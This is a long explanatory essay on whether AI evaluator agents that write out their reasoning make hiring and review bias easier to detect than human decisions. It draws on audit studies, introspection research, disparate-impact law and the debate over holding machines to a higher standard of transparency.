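# Can AI evaluators that show their reasoning answer the charge of hidden bias?

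## What the proposal is and the terms needed to judge it

An evaluator agent is an AI system that reads something, such as a job application, a loan request or a student's essay, and returns a decision, a score or a ranking. Some agents work in several steps and call other software, for instance to look up a professional license. The newer ones run on language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can write out reasons along with a verdict. People who hire, lend, admit, grade and referee often cannot say what moved their decisions, so bias can go unnoticed. The proposal is to hand such decisions to agents that show their reasoning, so that other people can check it.

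### One rejected application

Suppose an accountant applies for a job as a financial analyst at an insurance company. She is Black, her degree is from a historically Black college, and her résumé mentions that she coaches a girls' track team. The company rejects her even though she has the experience the advertisement asked for, and she suspects that her race or sex was part of the reason.

If a panel of three managers made the decision, the company can give the applicant their interview notes, their scores and whatever they remember. One manager may say that another candidate had stronger forecasting skills. That could be true, or it could be a reason the manager found afterward for a preference formed in the first minute, and the manager might not know which. The applicant would like to know what the panel would have decided if her file had listed a different college and been otherwise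 the same. Nobody can tell her, because the managers have already read the original file and can't judge the changed one as if they hadn't.

If an evaluator agent made the decision, the company can provide a score, a page of reasoning that compares the applicant's experience with the job description, and a log of what the agent looked up. It can also change only the name of her college in the file and run the evaluation again, as many times as needed.

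The page of reasoning, like the explanation the managers gave her, is an account in words of why she lost. The rerun is an experiment, and it would work just as well if the agent had written no reasons. Much of the scholarly case for machine evaluators depends on this kind of experiment, but the proposal is to rely on the written reasoning.

### The proposal at its strongest, and its three claims

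*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), written when AI evaluators produced scores rather than prose, makes the general case that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. When an employer hires fewer women than men, a court has to find out why, and the people who made the choices may lie or not know their own reasons. Nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code either, but an investigator can run it as often as necessary and inspect how it was built, including which data its builders used and which outcome they told it to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this lets the investigator separate possible causes of the gap that blur together when people decide: a rule that counts sex directly, a badly chosen outcome, the inputs, or inequalities that arose long before anyone applied, such as worse schools.

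Mullainathan, one of the four authors, had studied bias in both people and algorithms. His *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) describes a study of hiring managers for which the researchers wrote a bank of fictitious résumés, faxed them to employers, set up phone numbers with voice mail and waited for months. A later study tested a program that picks out patients for extra medical care by, in effect, asking it what it would do with a given patient, hundreds of thousands of times. The résumé study found bias on average but could not identify the firms at fault, while the team that studied the medical program soon built a prototype that would correct its bias. People may also see bias more readily in a machine. Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, reports research by Carey Morewedge of Boston University in which people recognized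 more of their biases in algorithms' decisions than in their own.

All of this comes with conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan also calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and noted in 2019 that the United States had no such regulation. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) again described the promise of algorithms but warned that, as then applied, they could increase the risk of discrimination.

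Exposed reasoning seems to strengthen the case. The accountant could learn why she lost by reading the reasons, without a statistician or a lawsuit. She could then point to the sentence that gets her experience wrong and ask the company to decide again. A supervisor could read a thousand such explanations and notice that "poor cultural fit" keeps appearing for applicants from the same few colleges. The company could then change the instructions and check that the phrase no longer hurt those applicants' chances. Managers who don't write down their reasoning give the accountant and their own supervisors nothing comparable to work with.

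That argument bundles together three claims:

- The machine is less biased than the people it replaces.
- The machine's bias is easier to find.
- The machine's stated reasons are what reveal the bias.

Each can be true when the others are false. The medical program Mullainathan describes, for example, had an immense bias that was easy to find. The program had affected roughly a hundred million people, and removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received extra help. Kleinberg and colleagues are hopeful that machines can be less biased, but only if the builders choose the right objective and data. Their main argument, which is persuasive, is about how easily an investigator can find bias.

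Their argument does not support the claim about stated reasons. In the systems they analyzed, a "trainer" learned from past cases and produced a "screener" that gave each applicant a number. The screener wrote no reasons, so investigators had to rely on records and reruns.

Some of their argument also fits language models poorly, though the rerun applies to them unchanged. If a company trains a screener to predict sales revenue, an investigator can ask whether revenue was the right thing to predict. A company that rents a general-purpose language model and writes a page of instructions has no comparable choice to disclose, because the developer trained the model on an enormous amount of text for purposes largely unrelated to hiring.

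### How a language model produces a decision and its reasons

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that its developers tune on text. When it runs, the network takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Activations are the numbers the network computes between taking in the text and producing the probabilities.

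To use the model as an evaluator, the insurance company gives it the job description, the accountant's résumé and an instruction to reason step by step and then answer "advance" or "reject." The model writes several paragraphs about her qualifications, one word at a time, and this text is called its chain of thought. The model then produces the word "reject" in the same way. The same network writes both the reasons and the verdict, rather than one part of the system deciding and another reporting the decision.

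The chain of thought can change the verdict, because the paragraphs the model has written become part of its input. This is why writing out intermediate steps helps language models with arithmetic and logic. But the résumé is still part of the input too, so the name of the college can affect the verdict through the model's activations even if the reasoning never mentions colleges. The name can also affect the reasoning itself, by making the model a little more likely to write "limited forecasting experience" than "solid forecasting experience," after which the rest of the reasoning follows logically from a biased premise. If the company asks for reasons only after the verdict, the verdict is part of the input when the model writes them, so they will tend to support it.

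Stated reasons are whatever an evaluator says in support of its decision, whether in a chain of thought or in a later explanation. They are plausible if a sensible reader would accept them, and faithful if they reflect what produced the decision. For example, "limited forecasting experience" is a plausible reason for rejecting a candidate whose résumé has one line about forecasting. But if the evaluator would reliably have accepted the same résumé with a different college, the reason is unfaithful, or at best leaves out something that mattered. A reader who sees only the original résumé and the stated reason cannot tell whether the college affected the decision.

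Engineers call a decision-maker a black box when outsiders can see its inputs and outputs but not its process. The term fits a hiring panel as well as a neural network. A chain of thought would show outsiders that process only if it were faithful; otherwise it is another output of the hidden process.

### What counts as bias

In ordinary speech, "bias" means both that some attribute shifts decisions and that the shift is unfair. It helps to use the word only for the first part, a systematic shift in decisions that some attribute causes. If an agent advances 50 percent of a set of files, but 40 percent of the same files when they name a different college, the college causes a shift of ten percentage points. Whether a shift is unfair is a separate question, since an accounting license also shifts decisions and the company wants it to.

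A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law or the decision-maker says must not count, such as the accountant's race. A proxy is a permitted fact that gives evidence of a protected attribute, as her college does about race and the girls' track team may do about sex. Deleting the protected attribute does not remove its proxies. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (2021) notes that hiring platforms strip gender and address from résumés and that other details can still encode them; a recruitment tool that Amazon later retired penalized résumés containing the word "women's."

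Many proxies are also legitimate evidence, which makes them hard to deal with. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ZIP codes, which track race closely in segregated cities but may also be relevant to a decision. Hiding race from an algorithm can even do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine high school teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm can learn that those students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it, only if it sees race, though the law may not allow that.

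American law recognizes two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an agent lowers an applicant's rating because she is a woman. It is banned even when the statistics behind it are sound. An employer with convincing evidence that women leave the workforce more often still may not penalize them for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). According to Jung and colleagues, the company had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, which shut out most Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance.

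Jung and colleagues think disparate impact is the better fit for algorithms, many of which never receive race as an input. They add that generative AI systems might favor vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit" in ways that disadvantage some groups. An agent that reads whole résumés raises both problems, because names, pronouns and club memberships appear alongside the work history.

The usual measure of unequal outcomes is the impact ratio. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools (American Legal Publishing) define it as one category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. If an agent advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 42/60, or 0.70. The familiar benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.80, comes from guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. Under these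 guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

The benchmark is losing its official standing. *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from the human resources association SHRM, reports that the commission has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines. Before the vote, The National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date and quoted the commission as saying that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. The arithmetic is still a useful warning sign, whatever its legal force.

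An impact ratio alone cannot show that an attribute caused anything, and adjusting for other factors can also mislead. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million police stops in New York City from 2008 to 2011 and showed that the racial gap in frisk rates depends heavily on which factors are adjusted for. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black ones and 58 percent of the Hispanic ones, a gap of 13 to 14 points. The gap shrank to 3 or 4 points after adjustment for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk, but was about 15 points after adjustment only for the estimated chance that the person was carrying a weapon.

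The middle figure is so low because the records include items such as "furtive movements," which are correlated with race but barely predict whether someone has a weapon. Adjusting for them hides part of the disparity. The risk estimates are imperfect, but large gaps remained even when the researchers allowed for errors of half the average rate at which frisks turned up weapons. An employer who compares applicants with equal scores for "fit" risks hiding a disparity in the same way that adjusting for furtive movements does.

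Matched pairs are a more direct way to test what causes an evaluator agent's decisions. A matched pair is two versions of one file that differ only in the attribute under test, such as the accountant's résumé with two different colleges. If the agent decides differently on the two versions, they form a flipped pair. A language model can give different verdicts on an identical file, so a single flip may be chance, and only a pattern over many pairs and repeated runs is evidence that the attribute affects decisions. If an attribute shifts decisions in this way but the agent's stated reasons seldom mention it, the bias is unverbalized. For example, the agent might reject more graduates of one college but write about forecasting every time.

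### Where evaluator agents are in use

Hiring is the main setting. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, and that these can reject qualified people for reasons no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Jung and colleagues describe generative AI as an increasingly common guide to employment decisions. Both are observers' descriptions rather than employers' figures, and neither distinguishes agents that write out their reasoning from tools that return only a score.

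According to Jung and colleagues, predictive models are common in lending and rarely take protected traits as explicit inputs. But a model that estimates the risk of default differs from an agent that reads an application and argues for a verdict. In grading and peer review, the relevant tool is the AI judge, a language model that compares or scores pieces of work. AI developers already use such judges routinely to score other models' answers, and the same method works on an essay or a submitted paper.

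## Measure how biased and how opaque the human evaluators are

The company should compare any agent that might replace the three managers who rejected the accountant with the managers themselves. To do that, it needs to know how much race, sex or the name of a college shifts the managers' decisions, and how much anyone can learn afterward about the reasons for those decisions. Psychologists have studied the second question for decades, usually by varying something in a situation, recording how people's choices change, and then asking people what influenced them.

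### How well people know their own reasons

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the most famous of these experiments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said it had not.

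Another of their experiments is closer to a job interview. Students watched a recorded interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly, and half saw him act cold and rigid. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both recordings, but most of the first group found them attractive and most of the second found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version got the cause backward, saying that these traits had made them like him less and denying that disliking him had affected how they rated the traits. A manager who turns down the accountant because of how she "presented herself" could be making the same mistake.

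People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and cut a description of a messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had read the shortened version predicted almost exactly the same effect. This suggests that both groups relied on a common-sense theory of what moves readers, and that those who had read the description had no special knowledge of what had moved them. A manager may likewise cite forecasting skills because forecasting is the sort of thing that ought to decide who becomes a financial analyst.

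These were small studies of mostly trivial judgments, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Others have disputed their conclusions ever since. In 1984, Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports as a rich source of data, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarized the subject is. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that skeptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is about. This argument has some merit, because a shopper who says that one pair felt finer may be reporting a real impression correctly without knowing that the position of the stockings produced it. But the accountant wants to know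 what produced the managers' impression of her, and a correct report of that impression may not tell her.

Later research found individuals giving reasons that could not be right. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent even counting those who said afterward that they had noticed something.

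Participants' explanations for choosing faces they had actually rejected were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for their real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when the chosen woman was blond. Others gave a reason that fit only the original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the photograph now in front of them looked solemn. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the swap with jam and tea in a shop, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to pensions and investments.

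Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. People can explain a choice they never made as fluently, specifically and confidently as one they did make, so those qualities are poor evidence that an explanation is true. The reasons people give for their real choices may still be true, but anyone reading the managers' interview notes has only the explanation to go on.

### When people can report their reasons

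The best evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these reported weights with the weights that best explained each person's choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of movies.

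Most decision scientists did not expect this result. When Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 of them, the average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and were paid for accuracy, did noticeably worse at working out that person's weights, so people were not simply inferring their own weights from their behavior.

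People were less accurate at describing their method, such as whether they had combined several attributes or let one decide. Between 35 and 47 percent got it fully right, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. A company therefore can't identify who explains their decisions reliably by asking who feels sure of their reasons.

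These results came from favorable conditions: the attributes were in a table, the stakes were low, and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues say that influences may be harder to notice when they aren't listed explicitly, and that people may be motivated not to recognize or admit their social biases.

The results conflict less with the stocking experiment than they seem to. Morris and colleagues asked people how heavily they had weighed factors they knew they were considering, whereas no shopper thought of position as a feature of the stockings. One of the accountant's managers might correctly report that forecasting counted twice as much as software skills, without knowing that the name of the accountant's college made her forecasting experience look weaker.

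### How large the bias is in the field

Correspondence experiments don't rely on self-reports. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings. A review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries (Quillian and Midtbøen, 2021) concluded that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Lippens and colleagues (2023) pooled nearly all the experiments published between 2005 and 2020 and found that discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive candidates was at least as severe.

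In the largest American experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Since roughly a quarter of the applications got a reply, the impact ratio was about 0.92, which would be well above the four-fifths benchmark. That benchmark, the usual warning sign, can therefore miss a bias that large audits repeatedly find.

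The average also hides large differences between employers. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. The older résumé study that Mullainathan described could not identify which firms discriminated, but Kline and colleagues, with more than 750 applications per company on average, identified 23 that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. A moderately biased agent might therefore reduce discrimination at one insurance company and increase it at another.

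For sex, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Kline and colleagues found no significant gap on average, because some companies favored men and others favored women. Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers involved, reports three replications of a famous study in which science faculty had favored a male applicant. The replications used nearly identical methods and much larger samples, and all three found a bias against men. A company that assumes it knows which sex its managers favor may correct for a bias they don't have.

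These experiments also have limits. Keita and colleagues note that a name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race. The experiments usually measure only the employer's first reply, so they leave out interviews and job offers. Like the other evidence so far, they give a rate for a group of employers or for one company and don't show whether bias affected any single applicant.

### Prestige and inconsistency in peer review

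Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, allows an unusually clean test of bias because reviewers can be shown the same paper under different bylines. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior colleague. When reviewers saw only the junior author's name, 65 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when they saw no name and 23 percent when they saw only the laureate's.

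A reviewer might defend some of this, because a strong record is evidence that an author's data and calculations are sound. But the reviewers' task was to assess the paper itself, and changing the author's name was enough to move it from probable rejection to a good chance of publication. The experiment used only one paper, and because a Nobel Prize is an extreme case of prestige, an ordinary reputation probably has a smaller effect.

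Human evaluators also disagree with one another, which is a different problem from bias. Suppose two managers each advance half the graduates of every college, but pick different people. Neither is biased by college, and their impact ratios are perfect, yet the accountant's result depends on which manager reads her file.

In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested how consistent their reviewers were by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, about a quarter. Because both committees rejected most submissions, this means each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. They estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

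Inconsistency and shared bias need different remedies. Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces inconsistency, because one reviewer's harshness offsets another's generosity. It does not reduce a bias they all share. If reviewers all admire Nobel laureates, a larger panel will just favor laureates more consistently. Likewise, an AI evaluator that gives nearly the same answer every time could seem better than a panel whose members disagree, yet be more biased.

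### What a human process leaves behind

After a hiring decision, a company usually has the applications, a list of who advanced, and any scores, notes and messages the managers wrote. Federal rules require most American employers to keep such records for a year, but do not require managers to write down their reasons. The company cannot rerun the decision from these records, but it can calculate impact ratios from the applications and outcomes if it knows applicants' race and sex. Any notes contain the managers' stated reasons, which have the weaknesses found in the experiments on self-report.

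Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, point out that recruiters, judges and doctors have no general obligation to explain how they reach decisions. They also found that people don't notice how little they know about how other people decide. In one experiment, about 400 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood how either a recruiter or an algorithm evaluates applicants from video interviews. The average was 5.9 for the recruiter and 4.2 for the algorithm. Other participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, and their averages were 3.7 and 2.9, which reduced the recruiter's lead from 1.7 points to 0.8. Bonezzi and colleagues think people overestimate their understanding of human decisions because they imagine how they would decide and assume that others work the same way. Whether machines should owe more openness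 than people is a separate question.

### What a well-run human process can achieve

Comparing a carefully designed agent with three managers informally discussing "fit" would be unfair, because companies can improve human decisions too, and some of the methods are cheap.

The best-supported one is the structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewers score each answer on a scale agreed beforehand. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, pooled decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Scores from structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.42 with later performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. This doesn't show that structured interviews are unbiased, because the measure of performance is often a supervisor's rating, which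 can itself be biased. But structure leaves managers less room to ask one applicant about forecasting and another about hobbies. It also produces a separate score for each answer, which a supervisor can compare across applicants.

Structure may also make the managers' explanations more trustworthy. A scorecard with six agreed criteria looks a good deal like the tables that Morris and colleagues used, unlike a conversation about "fit". This is a reasonable hope, but nobody appears to have tested whether the accuracy they found carries over to hiring.

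Fixing the criteria in advance also guards against evaluators changing their idea of merit to suit the person they already prefer. The classic experiment on this is *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), which Albiston (2012) presented to a University of California roundtable in *Empirically-Based Search Practices*. Evaluators considered a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated. Evaluators decided that the job called for whichever strengths the man had, though they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. When evaluators committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

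The original result has not held up well. A much larger replication, which combined material from this experiment and a later one by the same researchers, found that male evaluators tended to favor the woman and that criteria did not shift toward men overall. Some of the men who may have been overcorrecting had taken part in similar studies before, so the reversal may partly reflect people's awareness of being in a study. The replication did not retest advance commitment, which has some support from another field. Ebersole (2019) found that people judge a scientific study's methods more harshly when its results contradict their beliefs about home care and day care for children, and that this effect disappeared among people who had first committed to standards for judging the methods. Advance commitment is still worth having, since it requires almost nothing of a company and gives outsiders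 a standard to check the decision against.

The remaining method is blinding, which means hiding information that should not affect the evaluators' judgment. A famous example is having musicians audition for orchestras behind a screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) estimated that screens raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by half, though they acknowledged that some of their estimates were imprecise and that one effect consistently went the other way. The peer review experiment shows the effect of blinding more directly. With the names hidden, the paper's rejection rate was 48 percent, between the rates for the two names.

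Blinding does not always help the people it is meant to protect. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a French program in which firms volunteered to receive résumés without names. Those firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The volunteers were probably unrepresentative, because firms that already treated minority candidates favorably had less to fear from taking part, and anonymity then prevented that favorable treatment. Blinding is also incomplete, because proxies such as the accountant's college remain on the résumé and an interview reveals much of what the résumé concealed. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that minority applicants sometimes remove memberships that reveal their background, which may get them past a biased reader but also leaves out real experience.

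### Measuring one company's managers

Published averages don't show how the insurance company's own managers behave, but the company can find out a good deal about them before buying an agent. It can start with impact ratios from past hiring rounds. To measure inconsistency, it can have several managers score the same files separately and see how often they would have made different decisions.

Measuring bias requires matched pairs of files. A manager who reads both versions of a file will recognize the second, so the company has to give each version to different managers and compare the averages. This takes far more readers and files than the same test on a machine, and a small company may be able to detect only a large bias. It also helps to mix the test files into ordinary work, with the managers' general consent, because people who know that a particular file is a test may try harder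 to be fair.

The company can also check the managers' stated reasons with the method of Morris and colleagues. Each manager would score many files on the agreed criteria, decide each one, and then say how much each criterion had counted. An analyst could compare those answers with the weights that best explain the manager's decisions. This comparison would cover only the criteria on the scorecard, so the company would still need the matched pairs to learn whether the name of a college also affected the decisions.

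## Decide whether machines owe more openness than people

After measuring its managers, the insurance company knows roughly how biased they are and how little their explanations prove. It still has to decide how much openness to require of an agent that would replace them. It could accept an agent that is as hard to understand as the managers, since nobody demanded more of them, or it could require more openness because software can provide it.

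### What investigators can examine in an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues start with the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. Courts often want proof that a particular decision was discriminatory, which statistics about many decisions rarely provide. *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) concerned a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer. He used statistics to show that death sentences were more common when the offender was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected his challenge because the figures did not prove discrimination in his own case.

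Many employers make too few decisions to produce useful statistics. If a company has hired ten people for a job in five years, and twenty qualifications could have mattered, an analyst can't find enough similar applicants to compare. Asking the manager may not help either, since an answer such as "They seemed like good workers" could mean almost anything.

Building an algorithm forces people to be more specific. Someone has to choose the outcome it will predict, the information it will receive, and the procedure that will train it on past cases. Kleinberg and colleagues show that these three choices, together with real differences between groups, account for the entire gap in the scores that two groups receive. In a slightly simplified form, with D standing for the difference between the two groups' averages:

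D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

Here f is applicants' true productivity, g is the outcome the builders chose, h is the ideal prediction of that outcome from the information they supplied, and t is the score the screener gives. The equation is always true because everything on the right except D(t) cancels. It is useful because each bracket isolates the effect of one choice.

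Suppose a data-entry firm's screener scores men 10 points higher than women on average, though men are only 1 point more productive. The firm built the algorithm to predict hours at work, where men lead by 6 points because women do more of the child care, so the choice of outcome added 5 points. The best possible prediction of hours from the available information has a gap of 8 points, so the choice of information added 2. Careless training added the remaining 2.

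Nobody observes true productivity directly, so investigators in a real case can't fill in every term, but they can test each choice. They can compare the gap with the one another outcome would have produced. If the firm says it chose punctuality because it values punctuality most, they can check whether its old performance reviews mention punctuality. They can repeat the training, and if their version predicts much better, the firm's training was careless or rigged. They can also train the algorithm on invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group, and see whether it still prefers white applicants.

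With an algorithm, people can also measure what they would give up to reduce a disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with data on a national sample of students, holding the share of admitted students with grade averages below 2.75 at 14 percent. The admitted class was 7 percent Black when the algorithm had no data on race and 19 percent Black when it did, because high school records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. An admissions committee could not give a court comparable figures for its own decisions.

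All this depends on the safeguards Kleinberg and colleagues demand, stored components and access for investigators. They expect resistance because vendors want to keep their products secret and government agencies often lack the expertise to bargain with them. Storage also costs money, though they point out that after the financial crisis Congress made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

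### How much of this carries over to language models

Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the training procedure, the training data and the screener are all fixed, stored and open to inspection. A company that rents a language model typically has neither the training data nor a practical way to repeat the training. Nobody trained the model to predict a hiring outcome, so the equation also has no g, and investigators can't calculate the brackets without it.

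The company also loses a check on what the screener treats as relevant. An algorithm trained on a firm's own sales records gives weight to an applicant's name only if names help predict sales in those records. A language model's associations with a name or a college come from its general training text, and no step in the process compares them with how the company's analysts turned out. A trained screener can pick up unfair patterns, but only ones it finds in its data, whereas a language model may favor one college over another without any evidence that the college matters for this job.

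Investigators can still read the instructions the company wrote, see the complete file the agent received, and rerun the case with either one changed. But if the vendor has replaced the model since the decision, the rerun tests a different evaluator. If the agent looked things up online, the company needs a saved copy of what it found, because the pages may have changed. An agent might also search for different things when it sees a different college, so investigators should run the case both with the saved results and with fresh searches.

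So when applied to language models, the argument is still right that we can show whether an algorithm is biased, though mostly wrong that we can explain why. That is enough to make an agent more open to investigation than a manager, if someone keeps the right model and records.

### The case against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. One of their critics, Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

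1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to think that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to think that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The first premise rests mainly on evidence that people invent reasons after the fact. Zerilli and colleagues add that official procedures don't fully solve this problem. Judges must give reasons, but appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was truthful, so an important part of many judgments escapes review.

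For the second premise, Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain what something does. We can describe its physics, describe its design, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett called the intentional stance. People justify their decisions in the third way. A manager who turns down an applicant talks about experience and the needs of the job, and nobody expects an account of the manager's brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of a machine's decisions should be of the same kind. For example, a driver might learn that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had driven less at night. They prefer this to an account of the machine's inner workings, which most people could not use.

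They think scrutiny should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, and that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified where machines could be far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They saw no similar reason to ask machines for more transparency, because to their knowledge nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Kleinberg and colleagues published that argument the same year.

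### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that the double standard comes from overrating human transparency, and experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues support this. People overestimated how well they understood judges and radiologists, as they had with recruiters. On the same 7-point scale, people rated their understanding of how a judge assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending at 5.4, compared with 4.0 for an algorithm. Among people who first had to explain the process in detail, the ratings were 3.2 and 3.0, so the judge's advantage nearly disappeared. For radiologists reading scans, the advantage fell from 1.5 points to 0.3.

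Two further experiments, with 400 people each, tested whether people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. In one, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk, and told others that it is very difficult. All rated how well they understood a judge's or an algorithm's assessments before and after trying to explain them. Rated understanding of the judge fell by 1.4 points among those told the task was easy and by only 0.5 among the rest, who had started out less confident. For the algorithm, what people had been told made no reliable difference.

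The other experiment asked some participants to describe how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm before rating their understanding. This cut the drop for the radiologist from 1.1 points to 0.4 and again had no reliable effect for the algorithm. People seem to base their sense of how a radiologist thinks on their own thinking, and to do this less once they notice the differences.

These results weaken one reason for asking more openness of machines than of people, which is the feeling that we already know how people decide. They also suggest that fluent, humanlike explanations from an agent may mislead readers, who may imagine themselves in the agent's place, as they do with people, and feel that they understand it when they don't. Bonezzi and colleagues did not test this, since their participants saw no explanations written by an algorithm.

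### Where the double-standard argument fails

The first premise is plausible if transparency means giving an account in words. The managers and the agent can both give a sensible reason for rejecting the accountant, and neither reason proves what caused the rejection. But if transparency also includes letting other people experiment, the agent can be much more transparent than the managers. That makes the first premise true but also gives the company a reason to reject the second.

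Critics have made a similar point about feasibility. Zerilli and colleagues agree that there is some reason to make any decision as transparent as is reasonably feasible. If machines can easily be made more transparent than people, that principle already supports asking more of machines. Managers are also entitled to some privacy and would not put up with answering the same question a thousand times, but neither limit applies to software.

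The critics' main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. A sensor malfunctioned, and the plane's automatic stability system, which relied heavily on it, pushed the nose down. Someone who took the intentional stance would say the system believed the nose was too high. That is true in a way, but it doesn't identify the mistake, which was a design that let a single bad sensor bring down a plane. Similarly, the insurance company can't tell from "the agent thought her forecasting experience was thin" whether the fault lies in its instructions, the model or a failed lookup. This reply succeeds, but it only justifies asking for information that someone can use to find or fix a fault.

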